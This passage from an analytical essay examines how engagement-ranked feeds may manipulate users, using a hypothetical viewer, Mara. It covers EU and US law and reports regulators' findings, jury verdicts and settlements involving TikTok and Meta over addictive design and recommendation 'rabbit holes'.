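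The proposal would protect what she does as a customer, but her decision to skip lunch is not commercial, and neither is a change in how she sees her body. A feed that changed what she wanted from life without affecting her viewing or spending would be much harder to challenge under the proposal.

Consumer law also gives extra protection to vulnerable people, and Article 5(3) would update the test for who counts as vulnerable. Besides age and disability, a court could consider a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". An eating disorder could easily meet this test, but ordinary worry about one's weight might not, even if the company's software has learned to exploit it. Ströbele Romero quotes the Danish MEP Christel Schaldemose as saying that most people can be deceived online, so everyone is at risk. If she is right, a test based on grave circumstances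 would exclude many of the people at risk.

The seller of the meal plan would also face new limits. Article 12 would ban advertising that uses profiling to target children or that relies on sensitive data, such as health data. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 doesn't include it. So if the company inferred that Mara was feeling low and timed the advertisement to match, the seller's lawyers would argue that a low mood isn't health data. Mara could still try to rely on the general ban on unfair practices.

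### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 deals with features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks, which count the consecutive days someone has used an app. In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe that the term "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before this proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. According to Stanciuc, the test is whether a feature is designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be expected to do so. Graff's negligence standard is similar, and a company couldn't meet it just by saying that it meant no harm.

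The KIDS Act would ban such features for children and give adults a switch to turn them off. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, accepted that the features can harm adults too but said many adults like them, for example when a streak encourages them to exercise or learn a language. She said the switch would have to be "very visible".

The Commission had considered going further. In early 2025, one of its officials called turning off addictive features "a real possibility", and the options then included disabling them by default, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. The impact assessment examined a rule that would have done this for everyone. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission rejected the rule partly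 because of concerns that it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to the online rights group European Digital Rights, finds this reasoning hard to accept.

She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in to addictive features. Slaughter and May's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that 70% of respondents supported new binding rules on such features. If these two groups are the same, about 41% of all respondents wanted an opt-in (0.58 × 0.70).

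The figure is also weak evidence of what Europeans in general want. The European Commission warns in its *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) that the responses are not a representative sample. The consultation drew 4,324 valid submissions between July and October 2025, according to Freshfields' *Digital Fairness Act public consultation analysis*, and people who answer a consultation on digital fairness probably care about it more than most.

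A better argument for keeping such features off by default doesn't depend on polls. Mara's choice to turn autoplay on would be better evidence of consent than her failure to turn it off. The German MEP Katarina Barley objects to making users responsible for switching such features off. Her Dutch colleague Kim van Sparrentak fears another "stupid cookie banner" that makes users choose which addictive features to accept whenever they visit a website or app. She also points out that technology companies had asked for an opt-out.

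Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment chose to limit their phone use, which Virkkunen could cite as evidence that people use controls when someone shows them how. But those people had joined a study about phone use, and researchers walked them through it. In one survey, many YouTube users didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. Whether people use "very visible" controls will depend largely on how easy they are to notice in practice.

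Even a switch that worked perfectly would do little to change which videos Mara sees. With autoplay and endless scrolling turned off, she would have to tap for each new video or page, which might get her to bed earlier, but the diet video would still come first. A ranking that favours viewing time might also count as a feature that foreseeably encourages compulsive use, though neither Ströbele Romero nor Domínguez de Olazábal gives it as an example.

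A company might also argue in its defence that anyone who left autoplay on had accepted it. Domínguez de Olazábal wants lawmakers to make clear that an addictive feature can be unlawful manipulation even if users could have turned it off. This seems right, since a shop can't excuse a misleading price tag by offering to remove it on request.

### Too little or too much

Consumer advocates mostly want a version of this law. Albert, Sax and Helberger had called for an ambitious one in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) because manipulative and addictive design can systematically undermine people's autonomy. They see this design as a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. The European consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), citing a 2022 study in which 97% of the most popular websites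 and apps had at least one dark pattern.

Apple, Google and TikTok all said in the consultation that the EU already has enough rules, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, repeated this argument on the day the proposal came out. As Peters (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, the association complained that several authorities would police similar practices under different laws, and that regulators had yet to enforce existing laws consistently.

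The complaint about overlap is partly fair, but Mara's case shows why the existing rules may not be enough. The Digital Services Act has its exception, and the AI Act requires significant harm. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that consumer law often forbids deceptive design already, but she reaches the opposite conclusion to the industry's because the practices spread anyway while regulators had to prove unfairness case by case.

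CCIA Europe objects that if a company must foresee who is vulnerable, it may have to watch its users more closely and collect more sensitive data about them. The drafters seem to have partly anticipated this, since the articles on personalised advertising and pricing state that businesses don't have to process extra data to find out whether someone is a child or vulnerable. A company that ranks videos by predicted viewing time also watches Mara closely already, so it has little reason to object to using what it knows to protect her.

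### Free speech in the United States

In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech against the government. Users therefore can't invoke it against a private company's feed, though the company can invoke it to challenge laws that regulate its ranking.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, like a newspaper choosing which articles to print. The majority added that a government may not interfere with those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. A law against secretly boosting one political side would therefore be hard to defend under the First Amendment.

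The court deliberately did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, "giving them the content they appear to want", without any standards of the platform's own. Mara's feed, with its two predictions and two weights, is like this. Most real feeds aren't, because they also push down posts that the company considers low-quality. If a company cares less about what it shows people, its feed is more manipulative on Klenk's account, and its claim to be expressing anything could also be weaker.

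In 2024 California passed a law that restricts personalised "addictive feeds" for children unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand while a legal challenge continued, partly because whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on facts about the particular platform.

Courts are also much more suspicious of laws that depend on what speech is about. A state would need an exceptionally strong justification to ban showing diet videos to anxious adults, because the ban would single out a subject. A rule about autoplay would be easier to defend because it applies equally to videos on any subject.

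Opt-in rules also carry a legal risk. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. A platform could compare that law to one that made adults ask for a ranked feed. The comparison isn't very close, because the postal law singled out a political view and made people tell the government that they wanted to read it. But American judges take seriously the right to receive speech without having to request it first.

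The law professor Helen Norton argues in *Manipulation and the First Amendment* (2021) that governments can still regulate some manipulation. She focuses on hidden influence that serves the speaker at the listener's expense. Some interface features, she suggests, may be conduct rather than speech, and the First Amendment hardly limits the regulation of conduct. Others may be commercial speech, which courts protect largely because it informs listeners. Courts already deny protection to misleading advertisements because such ads don't inform anyone, and Norton thinks courts could treat manipulative commercial speech the same way.

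Autoplay fits the argument about conduct quite well, and a sign-up page that hides a monthly charge fits the argument about commercial speech. Mara's ranking doesn't fit either argument easily, because after *Moody* a company will say that ordering posts is speech, and most diet videos aren't advertisements. The videos may also be accurate, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that the government can't restrict truthful information out of fear that people will make bad decisions with it.

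A sceptic would add that officials could label any persuasive message they dislike as manipulative. Norton's focus on hidden influence in commerce limits this danger, but it also leaves out nagging and other open manipulation. The danger is a reason to prefer narrow rules about particular features to a general ban that officials would have to interpret.

### Legal tests and moral ones

The table compares the main legal tests with the elements philosophers disagree about. It includes the general ban on unfair business practices in the US Federal Trade Commission Act.

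| Legal rule | Harm needed? | Intent needed? | Must it be hidden? | What Mara could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of thought | Disputed | Disputed | No, but concealment may count | Complain against a state |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No, distorted choice is enough | No | No | Complain to a regulator, or sue for a loss |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34–35 | A systemic risk | No | No | The same, but a personal loss is hard to show |
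| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Significant harm, or its likelihood | The technique must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, or else subliminal | Only if subliminal | Complain to a regulator |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | No | No | No | Use consumer-law remedies |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | No | Foreseeable compulsive use is enough | No | Turn the feature off |
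| Federal Trade Commission Act | Substantial injury | No | No, but consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid the injury | Nothing under the act itself |

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the tests that philosophers find hardest to apply. Susser and colleagues require both intention and secrecy, which a regulator would have to prove from internal documents and users' states of mind. The European rules usually depend on an interface's likely effects, so a regulator can enforce them using experiments and audits. This makes them closer to Graff's account, or to Douglas's right, which doesn't depend on intent.

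Mara can waive a moral right, but she can't exempt a company from a ban like Article 10 by signing a waiver, just as customers can't exempt a restaurant from hygiene rules.

The biggest difference is who can complain. A driver who speeds past Mara's house breaks the law but owes her nothing unless he hits her. The duty to assess systemic risks is much like a speed limit, since the company could neglect it without doing anything to her in particular. The Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation when a platform breaks its rules, but only for "damage or loss". Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, which would give Mara access to the ordinary remedies of consumer law, including compensation, a lower price and a way out of the contract. The last two are of little use to someone who uses a free app.

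If the diet videos led Mara to eat better, she might still have been wronged, but she would have no loss to show a court. She doesn't have to show a loss to use the feed without profiling that Article 38 already guarantees her, or to use the off switch if it becomes law.

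## Cases brought against platforms over their feeds

Regulators and courts have begun to examine whether platforms' feeds break some of these laws. The companies dispute most of the accusations, and many cases have ended in settlements or are ongoing, so there are far more allegations than established facts.

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. If it suspects a breach, it first issues *preliminary findings*, which are similar to an indictment. According to IT-Online, which reprinted a Commission press release, the company can then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If it still thinks the company broke the law, the Commission can issue a final decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In 2026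 it issued three sets of preliminary findings about addictive design or ranking, two against TikTok and one against Meta, none of which is final.

### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and issued preliminary findings on the app's addictive design on 6 February 2026. The design includes endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The Commission said that constantly "rewarding" users with new videos fuels their urge to keep scrolling and shifts their brains into "autopilot mode", which research suggests may lead to compulsive behaviour and reduce self-control.

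The Commission accused TikTok of failing to assess this risk properly or do enough to reduce it. It said TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also said that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools and that its parental controls took extra time and skill to set up. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out features such as endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

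The Commission relied on TikTok's risk assessments, the company's internal data and documents, published research, and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction. This is good evidence of whether TikTok overlooked a warning sign, because investigators can compare what the company knew with what it wrote in its risk assessments. It is weaker evidence that the app puts users into "autopilot mode", the claim that matters most to a charge of manipulation because an app that does this bypasses people's reasoning. General research on compulsive behaviour can't show how often TikTok has this effect, or on whom.

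Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". Carolina Are, a social media researcher quoted in the article, thinks courts and policymakers want to test whether "addictive" is the correct term. The answer matters less to a complaint about rights, since a company could exploit someone's weakness of will without causing clinical addiction.

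On 10 July the Commission made a similar accusation against Facebook and Instagram. It found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to the mental health of users, including children, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* that the Commission told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, and that the maximum fine is around $12 billion. Meta, like TikTok, has the right to reply.

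The remedy proposed for Meta seems stricter than the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed four months later. The Act would leave such features on for adults until they switch them off.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The findings of 6 November 2026 come closest to Mara's complaint, because they concern which videos TikTok recommends. Officials said EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations, and that they knew of no similar enforcement action anywhere (Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

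The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* alleges that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can do harm when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. The full press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), gives the example of someone who repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss. The system treats this as a sign of interest, even if the videos upset the person.

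A system can misread Mara's worried viewing in this way, and it can misread likes and saves too. The German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that people may like a video because they think its subject deserves attention, or save it to criticise later.

Martin reports that investigators chose videos that were legal and followed TikTok's rules. They cited trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", in which a single video can look harmless but a long run of them may be harmful. Psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists helped the investigators study about 20,000 videos. The investigators also obtained internal documents and data from the company, and one official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm.

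This approach suits Mara's case well. None of the 18 accurate videos about weight that she was shown would justify a complaint by itself, so a regulator who checked them one at a time would miss the problem with the evening as a whole. The officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the results. The analysis also seems to have covered what TikTok shows people and how risky it is, but not whether the videos gave anyone a new desire to be thin.

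### What TikTok told the regulator

Large platforms have to publish their risk assessments, so we can compare the accusation with what TikTok had already written. Isola (2026) does this in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

In its 2025 assessment, TikTok calls a run of similar videos "Concentrated Content". It accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even if every video follows the rules. TikTok therefore concedes much of the Commission's premise. The dispute is mostly about how carefully the company studied the problem and whether its safeguards work.

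TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and social comparison. It rated the severity medium-high and the probability likely, and judged the risk remaining after its safeguards to be medium. Because these ratings cover the whole category, they don't show how serious each risk in it is. Isola objects that the assessment includes little about what TikTok shows people after they watch a first video: how often similar videos follow, whether they become more extreme, and whether they keep people watching longer.

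TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", software meant to break up runs of similar videos on subjects that may become a problem when repeated. The assessment doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok allows. To support its medium rating, TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the removals don't show whether a user still gets five videos in a row on the same theme. TikTok also reported how many people used its controls, which doesn't show whether the controls changed what those people saw.

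The assessment attributes the risks to adults partly to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". Mara did choose to watch the diet videos, so TikTok could make the same point about her. But she chose from the videos its ranking showed her, and TikTok can change that ranking far more easily than she can stop worrying.

A separate case concerns what a company owes people once it has a possible safeguard. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, about Chase Nasca, who was 16 when he took his own life in February 2022. He had been watching video after video about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld a change intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. US senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026.

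The review doesn't establish that the change would have saved him. Companies need control groups to learn whether a safeguard works, as medical researchers do. But medical researchers normally get permission from participants, or from a child's parents, before a trial. As with Facebook's experiment on emotions, someone could object to the lack of permission without proving that the experiment caused harm.

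### Why the "not interested" button fails

The Commission acknowledged that TikTok had taken some measures but preliminarily found them ineffective. It said that dispersion doesn't reduce repetition enough, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. It attributed this to the algorithm prioritizing viewing time over a user's request to see less of something.

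This is compatible with the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, in which TikTok's "Not interested" button worked better than skipping. Unwanted videos could return within minutes once the tapping stopped, according to PCWPlus' *Pár perc alatt elbukhat a TikTok „Nem érdekel" gombja*, a Hungarian report on the research.

Mara's feed shows how this could happen. Suppose tapping "not interested" takes three points off every diet video. The diet video's score falls from 4.1 to 1.1, and the cooking video, at 2.2, moves to the top. But some diet videos still appear, and she watches them. Once the system predicts that she will watch for 60 seconds, a diet video scores 6.1 before the penalty and 3.1 after it, so it returns to the top even though she never withdrew her request.

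The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Removing viewing time from Mara's formula leaves only the points from predicted likes.

| Version of Mara's formula | Cooking | Diet | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 4.1 | Diet |
| With a three-point penalty | 2.2 | 1.1 | Cooking |
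| With the same penalty, after the forecast rises to 60 seconds | 2.2 | 3.1 | Diet |
| Without viewing time or a penalty | 1.0 | 0.1 | Cooking |

When the score leaves out viewing time, the cooking video wins by ten to one even if Mara never finds the button. A video no longer scores higher just because her worry keeps her watching, so the company has lost one way of exploiting that worry.

The remedy has gaps. It would still count likes, which the Commission says TikTok misreads along with viewing time. If Mara started regularly liking diet videos and the predicted chance of a like rose to 25%, they would score 1.25 and return to first place. Some users rarely like anything, so the system would have little information about what they want unless TikTok asked them. People may also have good reasons to watch a video about an embarrassing illness to the end without wanting to like it. Explicit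 preferences are therefore essential to the remedy, and TikTok would have to give them enough weight to affect the ranking.

TikTok called the EU's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort "our platform's architecture and our commitment to user safety" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok could support that claim by showing that when users ask for less of something, they still see less of it weeks later.

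A final decision may take a long time. Isola told Stokel-Walker that the process had taken a year or more in earlier cases. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie estimates that a fine could reach about €10 billion, and notes that the Commission could order interim measures if users are at risk of serious harm. The Commission has also been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024, but had issued no findings by early November.

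Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired a rule in the proposed KIDS Act against relying *solely* on engagement signals to recommend content to children. The word "solely" could make the rule easy to satisfy. If a company added a tiny bonus for declared interests to a formula like Mara's, the ranking would no longer rely solely on engagement, but the diet video would still come first.

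### Verdicts in the United States

American courts have mostly heard claims about children, and two juries reached verdicts in the same week of March 2026 (Common Dreams, *"Earthquake for Big Tech"*, 2026).

On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for damaging the mental health of a young woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury determined that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (AP, 2026). The judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta and YouTube both appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

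This case most closely resembles Mara's, because one user complained about what the companies had done to her. The jury's finding and Klenk's account of manipulation both involve indifference, but the jury was concerned with indifference to people's well-being, while Klenk means indifference to their reasons. A company could care a great deal about its users' health and still keep them watching by methods that ignore their reasons. The finding is closer to Graff's view that a company wrongs people when it negligently puts them at risk, although Graff is concerned with risks to autonomy. The companies were also liable for harm, so a user whom the apps had hooked without harming would have no comparable claim, even if the companies had wronged her.

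The New Mexico verdict came a day earlier. The state accused Meta of knowingly damaging children's mental health and of hiding what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. The jury found thousands of violations, and the penalty was $375 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, display warnings and limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month (about three hours a day). Meta said it would appeal. Since much of the case was about concealment and exploitation, the verdict doesn't show what the jurors thought of how Meta ranks posts.

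### Settlements

In the largest case against Meta, dozens of states accused it of designing a product that it knew was dangerous for young users, and of lying about the danger. Meta called the claims "unsubstantiated". On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing (ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026)). The states put the figure at up to $17.1 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*.

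Under the agreement, which needed court approval, users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent could lift. They would no longer see how many likes a post had, and they could choose a feed that isn't personalised. New Mexico and Florida did not join.

TikTok settled with Alabama in September, just before a trial that would have made Alabama the first state to put its claims against TikTok to a jury. The lawsuit targeted the ranking more directly than most. It argued that TikTok knew children were harmed by the app's "addictive properties", namely an algorithm that selects highly specific content to suit each user's interests (Huamani (2026), in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*). TikTok agreed to pay at least $100 million. For teenagers in the state, it also agreed to limit use to two hours a day, block use between midnight and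 6 a.m., and offer a feed that isn't personalised. The company said its priority had "always been fostering a safe and positive space".

Katherine Robertson, chief counsel in the state attorney general's office, accused the platforms of "manipulating kids to get addicted to their product, essentially". TikTok settled, so no jury decided whether she was right. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid months of bad publicity. The size of Meta's payment suggests that it took the risk of losing seriously, but doesn't show which of the states' allegations it feared most.

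The Alabama settlement would stop a 15-year-old in the state from watching after midnight. But if her feed put diet videos first, she would still see them first at five in the afternoon unless she found and chose the other feed. European officials made a similar criticism, telling reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

The states' deception claims are closer to a familiar right than their addiction claims are. A company that lies to parents about the safety of its app wrongs them whether or not their children come to harm, and Gibert could explain this without any right against manipulation. But the wrong would be in what the company told people, since it could have run exactly the same feed while being candid about every danger.

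### Claims still pending

A second Los Angeles trial over harm to children's mental health was about to begin when Meta settled with the plaintiff on 30 October, during jury selection. The settlement left Snap, the company behind Snapchat, as the only defendant facing trial (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

The appeals could matter more than another verdict. A higher court might uphold the Los Angeles verdict or decide that the law doesn't allow such a claim, for example because the First Amendment protects some of the design choices. Neither ruling would settle whether the companies violated a moral right.

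### What a breach would establish

If the Commission confirms all its findings about the For You feed, it will have established that TikTok broke Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act by failing to assess a risk properly and to take effective steps to reduce it. Those findings would not show that TikTok manipulated any particular user or violated anyone's rights.

The Commission based these findings on the rules about systemic risk, not on Article 25, which forbids interfaces that manipulate people. That makes its task easier, since it doesn't have to decide what manipulation is or whether the order of a feed is part of an interface. But TikTok could then lose the case without a ruling on the question that matters most to Mara.

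A confirmed breach could still help her indirectly. TikTok's internal documents might show what its managers knew about people who keep watching videos that upset them, and when they knew it. If the company keeps using viewing time in the same way after the findings, its managers can't claim that nobody warned them, although they could still argue that the warning was mistaken.
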